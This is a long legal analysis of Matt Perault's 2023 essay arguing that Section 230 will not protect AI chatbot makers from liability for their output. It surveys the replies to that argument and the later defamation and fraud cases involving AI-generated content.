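# Matt Perault's argument that Section 230 will not protect ChatGPT

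## The 2023 essay and the law it interprets

In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023), Matt Perault predicted that US courts would deny AI chatbot companies the legal immunity that websites have for their users' posts. That immunity covers other people's words, and Perault expected judges to find that a chatbot's answers are, at least in part, the company's own.

Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, published the essay on 22 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the time, Perault directed the Center on Technology Policy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Lawfare now lists him as head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and as a senior fellow at New York University's Center on Technology Policy. The *Journal of Free Speech Law* republished the essay later in 2023 in a symposium on AI and speech.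 The journal version adds one word to the introduction ("user-generated", before "content") and leaves unchanged the key sentence, about a model that drafts text on a topic at a user's request.

Perault made a prediction and a recommendation, and a reader can accept either without the other. He predicted that judges would not apply Section 230, a 1996 statute, to protect large language models (LLMs), systems that train on large amounts of text and write new text in response to a prompt. He thought this liability would hold the technology back, so he recommended that Congress grant a limited, temporary immunity.

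### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 in response to a New York court ruling from the year before. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, the court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for a user's defamatory posts, partly because it screened posts on its bulletin boards. Defamation is a false statement of fact about someone that damages their reputation, and a newspaper that prints another person's defamatory claim can owe damages just as the original speaker can. The ruling therefore gave online services that wanted to avoid lawsuits a good reason to screen nothing. Section 230 remains in the U.S. Code under the heading *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*.

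Section 230's central sentence bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". The statute defines an interactive computer service as one that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server", which covers practically any website. It defines an information content provider as any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Perault calls the first a content host and the second a content creator. His argument depends on the words "in part", because they make a company that merely helped to develop a piece of content a provider of it too, and the immunity covers only content from *another* provider.

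Judges break the central sentence into three questions, which Perault lists and which come to this:

1. Does the defendant provide or use an interactive computer service?
2. Does the plaintiff want to hold the defendant liable as a publisher or speaker?
3. Did another information content provider supply the content at issue?

The defense fails if any of the three answers is no. Suppose a user of a social network falsely writes that a local accountant steals from clients, and the accountant sues the network. All three answers are yes, because the network gives many users access to its servers, the accountant wants damages from it for publishing the post, and a user wrote every word. The network can usually end the case at the start by filing a motion to dismiss, which a judge decides on the assumption that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The accountant can still sue the user.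 If one of the network's own employees had written the sentence instead, the third answer would be no and the network would lose its immunity, even though the company and its service would be the same.

At the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson questioned this three-part test. She told a lawyer that she did not see three elements in the statute but "literally a sentence", which Congress wrote so that platforms would not suffer for trying to screen out offensive material. The lawyer answered that anyone who reads the sentence closely has to ask the three questions. Perault uses the test as the lower courts apply it, which is reasonable in a forecast of what those courts will do.

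The three questions do not arise for some claims. Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and since 2018 it has allowed certain sex-trafficking claims. Perault's argument therefore does not cover a copyright suit over a chatbot's output. Most of the remaining claims, including defamation, fall under state law, where the immunity is strongest because it overrides any conflicting state rule.

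### What counted as "development" before 2023

Congress did not define "development", and Perault concedes that it is not entirely clear what it means to develop content only "in part". The 2008 decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* did the most to clarify the term. Roommates.com matched people who had a room to rent with people who wanted one. Before using the site, subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, along with their preferences about the same things in a roommate, by choosing from answers the site supplied in drop-down menus. The site also had a box for additional comments, where subscribers could write whatever they liked. Two fair housing groups sued, alleging that the site violated housing discrimination laws.

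The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the company had immunity for only part of its website. It had none for the required questions and ready-made answers. The judges reasoned that by requiring the information and supplying a fixed set of answers, the company had become "much more than a passive transmitter of information provided by others", a phrase that Perault quotes. It also had no immunity for the search and email functions, which used those answers to decide which listings a subscriber would see. It did have immunity for the comments box, because it had neither asked for nor suggested the discriminatory comments that some subscribers wrote there.

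This and similar decisions produced the material contribution test, which the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes. Under the test, a service loses the immunity if it contributed materially to what makes the content *unlawful*, not merely to the content itself. The court called the comments box a neutral tool because users could use it for lawful or unlawful purposes, and anything unlawful in the comments came from them.

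Courts reached opposite results in two later cases. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man searched for his own name on Google and found an entry that wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. Google's software had altered the source text by removing spaces and changing the font. The court called these "automated editorial acts" and held that they contributed nothing to the alleged defamation, so Google kept its immunity. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a website sold information from people's private telephone records. Outside researchers had obtained the records, so the information literally came from someone else. The court still held the company responsible for developing it, because the company had paid the researchers to get confidential records that it meant to sell, and the disclosure was itself the legal wrong.

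Courts also applied the idea of the neutral tool to recommendation algorithms. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that Facebook does not develop the posts its software arranges and displays, because the software matches posts to users by objective factors that apply to any content. In all these cases, the judges asked what the company itself had added and whether that addition was the illegal part, but none of the cases involved software that composes whole paragraphs.

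*Roommates.com* also established that one company can be both a host and a creator. The company was a protected host for one part of a subscriber's profile and an unprotected content provider for another. Perault blurs this in one place, writing that courts will probably exclude LLMs "because they are information content providers, rather than interactive computer services". OpenAI surely runs an interactive computer service, since millions of people reach its servers, and it can be a content provider at the same time. The slip does little to weaken his prediction, because a "no" to the third question defeats the defense whatever the answer to the first. Elsewhere he allows that ChatGPT might count as a content provider in some products and not in others.

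### *Gonzalez v. Google*

The Supreme Court had never interpreted Section 230 when it heard *Gonzalez v. Google* on 21 February 2023, the day before Perault's essay appeared. Islamic State attackers had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015. Her family sued Google under federal anti-terrorism law, claiming that YouTube had helped the group by recommending its videos. The Ninth Circuit had held that Section 230 barred the suit. The family's lawyer, Eric Schnapper, argued that YouTube itself produced the recommendations and their thumbnail pictures.

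The case was not about chatbots, but Justice Neil Gorsuch brought them up in a question. He began with the statute's definition of interactive computer services, which includes "access software providers", companies whose software does such things as "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Gorsuch reasoned that a company can do all of that and remain a protected host, and that it must do something more to become a content provider. He then restated what he took to be Schnapper's view, that artificial intelligence can generate content even when it follows neutral rules. As an example, he said that AI today writes poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". Such output, he said, is not protected, and then he added, "Let's assume that's right, okay?" On that assumption, he asked how the Court should treat YouTube's recommendations.

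Perault writes that Gorsuch "stated that LLMs would likely not receive Section 230 protections". That is too strong, although Perault quotes the words "Let's assume that's right" a moment later. The Washington Examiner went further with the headline *AI chatbots aren't protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says*. In the Supreme Court transcript, the remark is a premise in a question, and Gorsuch attributes the underlying idea to Schnapper, the lawyer he is questioning. The passage mentions neither ChatGPT nor language models. Schnapper replied, to laughter, that it was "not our theory", before agreeing with the analysis. When Justice Clarence Thomas returned to the point with the next lawyer, he called it "Justice Gorsuch's hypothetical". The exchange does show that one justice could draw Perault's distinction directly from the statute's text and found it natural enough to build on. But it is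 weak evidence of how the Court would rule, and it is not binding.

On 18 May 2023, as Proskauer's *Antitrust and Section 230* (2023) recounts, the Supreme Court issued a short unsigned opinion in *Gonzalez v. Google* that vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back without addressing the scope of the immunity. In a companion case decided the same day, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the justices had rejected a nearly identical claim under the anti-terrorism law. The Gonzalez family's complaint therefore appeared to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief", in words that Reason quotes from the opinion, and the justices saw no need to decide whether Google was immune from it. Perault had written that a win for the family would give courts a "beachhead" for holding platforms liable for what their algorithms select. The opinion neither gave the family that win nor endorsed the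 broad immunity Google had argued for. At the end of the year, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Supreme Court had never interpreted Section 230.

### Losing the immunity is not losing the case

Google did not need Section 230 at the Supreme Court, because the claim against it was weak. Perault predicts only that AI companies will lose a defense, and as the Congressional Research Service notes, a plaintiff who gets past Section 230 must still prove the underlying claim. If Perault is right and a chatbot, not a human user, produced the sentence about the accountant stealing from clients, the company cannot use Section 230 to end the case. But the accountant still has to prove the elements of defamation, including that the statement was false, that it reached someone else and that the company was at fault. Fault is hard to prove when no employee ever saw the sentence.

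Four years after Roommates.com lost its immunity for the drop-down answers, the case returned to the Ninth Circuit on the merits. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com, LLC*, Chief Judge Alex Kozinski (2012) held for the court that the housing discrimination laws do not apply to a person's choice of roommate, so the content the company had helped develop was not unlawful.

Much of the *Gonzalez* argument concerned the distinction between immunity and liability, which Justice Jackson complained the lawyers were conflating. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Gonzalez v. Google Oral Argument*, Malcolm Stewart, who argued for the federal government, illustrated the difference with a hypothetical law under which no bookseller is liable for the contents of any book. If a customer asks for a title and the bookseller says it is on the table over there, the law does not cover that remark,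 because it is the bookseller's own, but nobody could win a lawsuit over it. Stewart expected most suits about a platform's own choices to fail too, and he pointed out that judges could throw out the weak ones on a motion to dismiss.

Several justices still worried about the cost of being sued, which a company bears even if it wins. Justice Elena Kagan told Stewart that he was "creating a world of lawsuits" even if few of them succeeded, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh doubted that anyone could predict how few. Immunity is most valuable early in a lawsuit, when it can end the case before anyone has to argue over what was true or who was at fault.

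Perault shares the worry, and his case for a new law rests on it. But his wording sometimes confuses being liable with being unable to use Section 230 as a defense. He writes of "finding LLMs liable for content" when his argument supports only the claim that the companies could not use that defense.

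## The argument that a language model develops content, and the replies

Perault needs only a few paragraphs to explain why he expects AI companies to lose the Section 230 defense. Written out as steps, his argument is:

1. Section 230 protects a company only against claims over information that *another* information content provider supplied.
2. Anyone responsible for creating or developing information, even in part, is a provider of that information.
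3. A large language model that drafts text on a topic for a user, or writes a summary of search results, develops that text at least in part.
4. So the company that deploys the model cannot use Section 230 against a claim over that text.

The first two steps paraphrase the statute, and the third is Perault's own judgment. He points out that Twitter users write their own tweets and an ordinary Google search mostly lists existing pages, whereas ChatGPT writes the text itself. He finds it hard to imagine a court deciding that this is not development. But he thinks a court might let a company keep its immunity if its product uses the model only to rank search results or highlight passages in them.

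### Who the provider is

Perault's conclusion does not follow directly from the third step. He predicts that courts will find "ChatGPT and other LLMs" to be information content providers, but under the statute only a "person or entity" can be one, and software is not obviously either. Taken literally, his phrasing would even reverse his conclusion, because if ChatGPT were itself a provider and OpenAI only its host, ChatGPT's answers would come from *another* provider and OpenAI would be immune.

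Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (January 2026) discusses this possibility, along with the law professor Eugene Volokh's objection that immunity for an AI program's libels would leave the injured person with nobody to sue. Chris Cox, the former congressman who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, rejected the underlying idea in an interview for Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn't protect AI chatbots* (2023), saying that people, "not algorithms", will be responsible in the end. Volokh's own version of Perault's argument, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, avoids the problem by treating the company as the entity that develops the content, because it makes and distributes the program that composes the accusation.

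The argument is weaker when two companies are involved. A small firm that builds OpenAI's model into its own app could argue that OpenAI is the other provider. Jess Miers, Perault's main critic, raised a similar question in an interview with Hendrix, *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability* (2023). She asked which company would be liable if YouTube used OpenAI's software to write a defamatory title for someone's video. She did not have an answer, and neither does Perault's essay, which lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google together as companies that deploy these tools.

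Perault's other mistake, which matters less, is to treat host and content provider as mutually exclusive. Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, expects many generative AI systems to count as interactive computer services too.

### Developing the text or developing the illegality

Nobody in this debate disputes the first step. The second is a fair paraphrase of the statute, but courts narrow it with the material contribution test, which Perault does not mention. He asks whether the model develops text, but under that test a judge would usually ask whether the company contributed to what makes the text illegal.

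Companies can do a good deal to other people's material without failing the test. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google*, one of the cases Ryan discusses, Google turned address information from third parties into pins on a map, and a federal appeals court held that this choice of presentation did not make Google a content provider. But in *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), the Ninth Circuit found that Facebook had co-developed housing advertisements because it created the categories and menus that let advertisers exclude protected groups.

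So the third step does not fully support Perault's conclusion. A model that writes a paragraph surely develops it, but whether the company also developed the unlawful part depends on where that part came from. Most of the replies to Perault are about that question.

### Prompts, snippets and autocomplete

Miers replied in March 2023 in the Techdirt article *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She had earlier worked at Google and was then legal advocacy counsel at Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon. She told Hendrix that the partners have no vote on the group's positions, though they stood to gain from this one. A reader complained under the article that it did not disclose her job. Miers also debated Perault on a Lawfare podcast about whether ChatGPT's output is third-party content.

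Miers argues that everything in ChatGPT's output comes from someone other than OpenAI. The user writes the prompt, without which the system produces nothing, and the training text from which it assembles its answer comes from the public web. She compares ChatGPT to the comments box on Roommates.com, a blank form that users can fill with lawful or unlawful requests, and adds that OpenAI tries to block the unlawful ones. In her view, OpenAI would lose its immunity if it hard-coded unlawful responses.

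Her precedents come from search engines, and the better one for her is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, which concerned a Google snippet. Judge Sutton recounts in that case that the entry Colin O'Kroley found under his own name put the words "indecency with a child" just before the title of his own, unrelated case. Google's excerpt had run the two together, so the false impression came partly from how its software cut the text. Google still kept its immunity, even though, as Justia's *O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc* (2016) notes, it left the entry up after he complained.

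In *Obado v. Magedson*, Dennis Obado sued over search results and over autocomplete suggestions that paired his name with the word "criminal". The court held that Section 230 covered both, because the suggestions showed only that other websites and users had already connected his name with the suggested terms. The Congressional Research Service found just two rulings on autocomplete, both by trial courts, which is thin support for applying the law to a new technology. It accepts, however, that the reasoning could apply to a model that predicts the next plausible word.

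In both cases, however, the words already existed somewhere, and Volokh builds his reply on this difference. Courts have protected even people who copy a defamatory passage from the web and paste it into their own blogs. But a blogger who writes a new accusation has no immunity, he points out, even if every word in it came from a different web page. He thinks the same is true of an AI program that composes a libel from text containing no such accusation. Miers quotes a line from the *Roommates.com* opinion in which the judges promised immunity to sites that do not encourage or require illegal content. Volokh answers in his post on The Volokh Conspiracy that the judges were writing about sites that republish what users type in.

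John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge disputes the training-text argument in *Sorry Sydney*. He imagines watching conspiracy videos on YouTube and then making his own video that repeats the defamatory parts. He would be liable for his video, and having learned it all on YouTube would be no defense. At most, he adds, the people who wrote the training text, the AI company and perhaps the user are co-creators of an answer. The company would then still be responsible for it "in part", which is enough to lose the immunity.

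Miers has conceded that the training-text argument is not her best. Replying to a reader under the Techdirt article, she wrote that the strongest argument is that "the content creation rests with the user that provides the query". But a chatbot's answer can contain an accusation that the query did not, as when a user asks whether an accountant has a criminal record and the chatbot wrongly answers yes. The comments box on Roommates.com, by contrast, displayed what subscribers typed, so anything discriminatory in it was theirs. The prompt argument is much stronger when the user supplies the libel or elicits it with a leading question.

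Her own account of the case law supports the same conclusion. She told Hendrix that a service may edit, remix and rearrange other people's content if it does not change the "underlying meaning". When he asked about AI-written video titles, she said that a title reversing the video's message could well count as YouTube's material contribution. An invented conviction changes the meaning of the source material at least as much as such a title does.

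Miers has since changed her mind. In January 2026, by then a law professor at the University of Akron, she told Reason that chatbots "don't merely 'remix' third-party content" but express their developers' editorial framing, which makes the companies at least partial creators and puts them outside Section 230. She still supports immunity for some of what AI products do. At a Cato Institute event the following month, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026), she said that ranking content, curating databases and making edits that preserve meaning are "classically protected activities", and she warned against a blanket rule that would exclude them. Perault made a similar exception for ranking and highlighting in 2023.

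### Retelling and inventing

The most useful reply to Perault is *Authorbots* (2023), by Bambauer and Surdeanu, a lawyer and a computer scientist at the University of Arizona. They sort ChatGPT's answers by where the defamatory claim came from, and on that basis expect Section 230 to protect ChatGPT's makers "in many cases".

If the claim has no basis in the training text, they think the system is probably at least partly responsible for it, and the immunity fails. If ChatGPT rewords a claim from the training text, they expect immunity, because most courts treat restating and summarizing as ordinary work for a publisher. A verbatim or nearly verbatim copy is an easier case for immunity. They suggest asking whether the system has produced any new "semantic content", meaning a new claim as opposed to new wording. They find the case hardest when an answer turns defamatory only because the user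 asked a leading question, and they know of no precedent for it.

Some of the technical description in *Authorbots* is out of date. Few people would now write that these systems cannot reason and merely "regurgitate". But the legal argument depends only on the distinction between repeating someone else's accusation and inventing one. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, made the same distinction to Hendrix. If a user asks ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis, he said, the answer is a blend of thousands of existing explanations. If a user asks what scandals a named person has been involved in, the system may make some up. "The claim that James Grimmelmann beats puppies", he said, would not have come from any source, so the system would have contributed materially to its illegality.

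Bambauer and Surdeanu also consider whether courts might treat ChatGPT as a neutral tool, since it is not designed to produce libel. They think this depends partly on how often it defames people in response to neutral questions, which someone would have to measure. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that he expects courts to keep extending the immunity as far as possible, and noted that some have excused companies whose algorithms are "content neutral". But in the cases that established the idea, a user or a website had written the offending words. A neutral process does not show that someone else wrote ChatGPT's output, and the Congressional Research Service observes that a court could skip the neutral-tool question if it found that the AI provider had created the output.

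*Authorbots* includes a fact that weakens its conclusion. OpenAI employs or contracts with people who choose new training material and grade the system's answers, and Bambauer and Surdeanu admit that this work "might well place OpenAI outside Section 230's safe harbors". Under the material contribution test, though, a plaintiff would need to connect that work to the particular falsehood, and it is not obvious that graders who reward accurate answers have contributed to an inaccurate one.

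### The statute's authors

Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, agree with Perault. In a Fortune commentary, Wyden and Cox (2023) wrote that the law does not protect anyone who develops content even in part, and that applications like ChatGPT "by definition, create content". They had already voiced doubts about such protection to Perault, who co-hosted the Lawfare podcast episode *Cox and Wyden on Section 230 and Generative AI* (Jurecic, Perault and colleagues, 2023). When Marketplace asked Cox about a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexually harassing a student, he said that Section 230 "clearly would not protect that". In January 2026, after users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had it make sexualized images of real people, Wyden told Gizmodo that chatbots "are not protected by Section 230 for content they generate" (*Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass*).

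Neither man has an obvious motive to read his own law narrowly. Cox disclosed in the Fortune piece that he is a director of NetChoice, a technology trade group, so if his view affects his associates' interests at all, it goes against them. Still, their opinion carries less weight than it seems to, because judges interpret the text that Congress passed and are not bound by what two legislators say about it 27 years later. Their short statements, like Perault's essay, also do not explain why creating content amounts to contributing to what is unlawful in it.

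### One accusation in four versions

Take the accountant from the earlier example, who has never stolen anything, and suppose that a chatbot's text damages the accountant's reputation in one of four ways:

- **Quotation:** A web page says that the accountant steals from clients, and the chatbot quotes the page exactly.
- **Summary:** The chatbot reports the same page accurately in its own words.
- **Invention:** Nobody has ever accused the accountant of anything, and the chatbot tells a user that the accountant has a conviction for embezzlement.
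- **Spelling:** A user writes that the accountant "steels" from clients, has the chatbot correct the spelling, and posts the result.

The accountant sues the chatbot's maker for defamation. In every version, the answer to the first question is yes, because the company gives many users access to its servers. The answer to the second is also yes, because the accountant wants damages for the publication of a false statement. Section 230 protection therefore depends on the third question, whether another information content provider supplied the content. None of these writers discussed all four versions, so some of the entries below are inferences from the reasons they gave.

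| | Quotation | Summary | Invention | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perault | Probably immune | Not immune | Not immune | Probably immune |
| Miers in Techdirt | Immune | Immune | Immune | Immune |
| Bambauer and Surdeanu | Immune | Probably immune | Probably not immune | Probably immune |
| Volokh in The Volokh Conspiracy | Immune | Possibly immune | Not immune | Immune |
| Bergmayer for Public Knowledge | Probably immune | Probably not immune | Not immune | Probably immune |
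| Wyden and Cox | Probably immune | Probably not immune | Not immune | Probably immune |

Correcting spelling is the easiest case because the *Roommates.com* judges addressed it directly. They wrote that a site operator who corrects a user's spelling keeps its immunity, since the edit is unrelated to any libel in the message. But an operator who deletes the word "not" from a user's message saying that someone did *not* steal something loses its immunity, because the deletion creates the libel. If the chatbot's correction had turned a denial into an accusation, the company would likely lose its immunity too.

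Only Miers would have granted immunity for the invention, and her 2026 remarks suggest that she no longer would, at least when the user has not deliberately got around the company's safeguards. Immunity would also harm the accountant most in this version, because there is no writer of a web page or post to sue, as there is in the other three.

The writers disagree mainly about summaries. Perault explicitly counts summarizing as development, and Bergmayer's YouTube comparison seems to cover it too, since the new video only repeats what other people said. Volokh, who otherwise endorses Perault's analysis, concedes in a footnote that a company may still be immune if its program accurately restates its training text. Under the material contribution test, Volokh and the Arizona paper have the better argument. The accusation is what makes the statement defamatory, and it came from the web page;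 the chatbot only rephrased it. Perault's third step is therefore too broad as written, although it is right about statements the chatbot invents.

However, a company may find it hard to benefit from the exception, because it would have to show that its chatbot repeated an accusation rather than made one up. Bambauer and Surdeanu point out that ChatGPT does not track where its answers come from. The company can produce the source if the chatbot was summarizing a page it had just found through a search. But if the answer came from the training data, the two sides may have to argue about its origin, and a judge cannot easily settle that dispute on a motion to dismiss.

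## What courts have decided about AI-written content since 2023

The closest test of Perault's prediction so far involved advertisements, not a chatbot. On 24 March 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in northern California refused to let Meta use Section 230 to end a fraud suit, because Meta's own generative AI had allegedly written part of the fraudulent advertising. Courts have also ruled in cases involving chatbot makers, but on other questions.

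### *Bouck v. Meta*

The plaintiffs lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk people into buying a cheap stock and then sell their own shares while the price is high. Ads on Facebook and Instagram promised high returns, and people who clicked on one landed in a WhatsApp group where scammers pushed shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The shares ended up nearly worthless. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of Seeborg's order.

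The complaint named three Meta advertising tools. Flexible Format picks the images, layout and placement that Meta predicts will work best. Dynamic Creative combines an advertiser's pictures, videos and text into different versions for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write variations of the text, alter images and add buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group. According to the complaint, the scammers used these tools to run at least 86 variations of ads in which Savita Subramanian, a respected market observer at Bank of America, appeared to offer stock tips.

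Seeborg described a Reuters journalist's experiment to show what Advantage+ Creative can do. The journalist requested an ad asking people if they were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced ads with that line and others with new lines, including "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system", although the journalist had not mentioned any system.

Meta's defense depended on whether someone else had supplied the content. Seeborg applied the material contribution test. He reasoned that the ads were unlawful because of their false statements, some of which the plaintiffs alleged Meta's software had generated. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that everything objectionable came from the scammers. Seeborg accepted that the software would not have produced the language "without the inspiration from the scammers", but he concluded that the language "is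 still the creation of Meta".

That rejects the argument Jess Miers considered her strongest in 2023, that the user who writes the prompt creates the content. The facts also favored Meta more than they would favor OpenAI in an ordinary libel case. The scammers asked for fraudulent ads, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether an accountant has a criminal record is not asking for a lie. A judge who denies immunity when the user requested the falsehood would be unlikely to grant it when the software made one up without being asked.

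Still, Seeborg was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where Meta had a heavy burden. He explained in a companion decision from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), that Section 230 is an affirmative defense that the defendant has to prove, so plaintiffs survive the motion if they allege facts that could put the defense in dispute. Nobody had yet established which words in the China Liberal ads came from Meta's AI. The "proven system" line came from the journalist's test, and Seeborg held only that it was "at least plausible" that Meta had written some of the fraudulent statements. Because he is a trial judge, his decision does not bind other judges.

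Seeborg relied on *Forrest v. Meta Platforms*, a 2024 decision from the same court. Scammers had impersonated a prominent businessman in ads for sham cryptocurrency investments, and he sued Meta, which invoked Section 230. The judge in that case let the suit proceed because he saw a "quintessential factual disagreement" over Meta's role in creating the ads. The businessman had alleged that Meta "drives and ultimately determines" what finished ads look like, and that its AI adjusts them to suit the audience. Seeborg thought the *Bouck* plaintiffs had the stronger case, because they alleged that Meta had generated new text and images in addition to changing how the ads looked.

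*Forrest* is more vulnerable than *Bouck*. If a company can lose its immunity by optimizing an ad's appearance, it is hard to see why Google kept its immunity in *O'Kroley*, where its software created a false impression by cutting and reformatting text. *Bouck* can stand without that reasoning because the plaintiffs alleged that the software wrote false statements.

Law professor Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* suggests a broad reading of *Bouck*, under which Section 230 covers a model's output only when it copies a source or a user's words verbatim. Perault's third step is much the same, and on that reading a company would have no immunity for its chatbot's summaries. But Seeborg did not need to go that far, because the new sentences in his case were themselves fraudulent, not accurate summaries.

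Seeborg also held that the plaintiffs had stated a claim for aiding and abetting fraud, which requires actual knowledge of the fraud. He called the ads "facially ridiculous" and said that a jury could infer knowledge from their passing Meta's review, even though that review was largely automated. He thought Meta might also have gained knowledge when a scammer asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits. Goldman objects that Seeborg did not adequately address when a machine "knows" something. If other courts follow Seeborg, plaintiffs may find it easier to show fault in cases where no employee read the offending sentence.

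### *Suddeth v. Meta*

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a suit over a very similar scheme, this time accepting Meta's Section 230 defense. John Suddeth, an investment professional in Florida, had sued on behalf of financial advisers whose names and faces scammers used to promote another Chinese penny stock, Pheton Holdings. The stock lost about 90 percent of its value within minutes in July 2025.

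Suddeth's complaint blamed the scammers alone for making the ads, which they had uploaded themselves, and accused Meta of using machine learning to show the ads to as many receptive people as possible. The plaintiffs argued that Meta had developed the message by amplifying it. Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He followed two Ninth Circuit decisions that had protected features for connecting users and spreading their posts, one about a website where a man had found the drugs that killed him and one about the dating app Grindr. He wrote that Meta's tools, like those in the earlier cases, were neutral about content.

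Perault made nearly the same distinction in 2023, when he thought a company might keep its immunity if it used a model only to rank or highlight other people's material. But the different outcomes in *Bouck* and *Suddeth* depended on what the lawyers alleged. The scammers who impersonated Suddeth may well have used Advantage+ Creative too, but the complaint did not claim that they had, so Seeborg had no reason to consider it.

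He let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. They dropped the claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation happened only in WhatsApp chats, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026). Meta called the concession "fatal" and invoked Section 230 again. Seeborg heard arguments in August and, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*, called Meta's "very compelling".

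### Why the *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost

On 11 June 2026 Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* as well. Goldman, who quotes the second order, explains that the theory the plaintiffs had used to get past Section 230 meant that another law barred their claims. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 blocks most class actions that use state law to sue over false statements connected with buying or selling certain securities. Seeborg wrote that the plaintiffs, who had sued under state law, were "trying to have it both ways". If Meta had helped to create the fraudulent ads, he reasoned, they were suing Meta over its own false statements, which had led them to buy stock. If those statements had not influenced their purchases, the claims failed anyway.

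In July another judge in the same district dismissed two similar suits, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, on the same ground. Goldman thinks the *Bouck* plaintiffs could in theory bring a federal securities claim but probably will not, because such claims are hard to plead.

The June order did not withdraw the March ruling on Section 230, but because Meta had won the case, it no longer had a reason to appeal that ruling. The 1998 act applies only to securities cases, so it would not block a suit by someone defamed in an AI-written ad.

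### Defamation suits against chatbot makers

The claims in *Starbuck v. Google* match the version of the accountant example in which the chatbot invents the accusation. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that Google's chatbots told users he had committed sexual assault, shot a man in the leg and taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. He lists 22 such statements from August to October 2025 and says the chatbots also made up sources for them. Google did not argue that any of the statements were true.

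On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge denied Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Google had argued that Starbuck failed to properly allege damages or to show that anyone else had received the allegedly defamatory statements. It also argued that he had not shown actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Google did not raise Section 230 in the motion, and the opinion does not discuss it. Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI's output can be defamatory, and Adams wrote that she did not have to take "a deep dive into those novel issues".

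In Delaware, a claim survives at this stage if success is merely possible. Adams therefore accepted, for the time being, a chatbot's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck called the chatbot unreliable everywhere else in his complaint. Starbuck also said that he had sent two notices to Google's legal department before the statements at issue appeared, and Adams thought it possible that the people responsible had read the notices and done nothing.

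Adams did not rule on Section 230, so her decision neither confirms nor refutes Perault's prediction. Google's choice not to invoke the law is mild evidence in his favor. The company has used Section 230 successfully for years, and a successful defense here could have ended the case without any dispute over who had read what. This suggests that Google's lawyers doubted the defense would work, but they may have preferred arguments with more precedent or wanted to avoid an unfavorable ruling on a question that matters to Google far beyond this case.

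OpenAI won an earlier defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, without a ruling that Section 230 protected it. In May 2025 a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case before trial but usually after the parties have exchanged evidence. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says the court applied ordinary principles of fault and damages. The court found that, given ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable person would have taken its output as fact. It also found that OpenAI had been neither negligent nor malicious, because it had worked to reduce invented answers.

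Google cited *Walters* in its motion against Starbuck, but Adams distinguished it because the Georgia court had ruled on evidence, and she did not yet know what warnings Google's users had seen. So AI companies can win defamation suits without immunity, but they may have to go through discovery first.

### Suits over deaths and violence

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the best-known chatbot suits, a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI app over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She declined to decide whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, which Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls a "punt" on the company's First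 Amendment defense.

Character.AI apparently never raised Section 230 in the case, so the judge did not rule on that defense. An interviewee told Fortune in October 2025 that the company had tried several other defenses, and took the omission as "kind of a recognition" that this one was probably not valid for chatbots. That may be right, but the company also had some reason not to argue that its chatbot's words were someone else's, since it wanted them to receive constitutional protection as speech.

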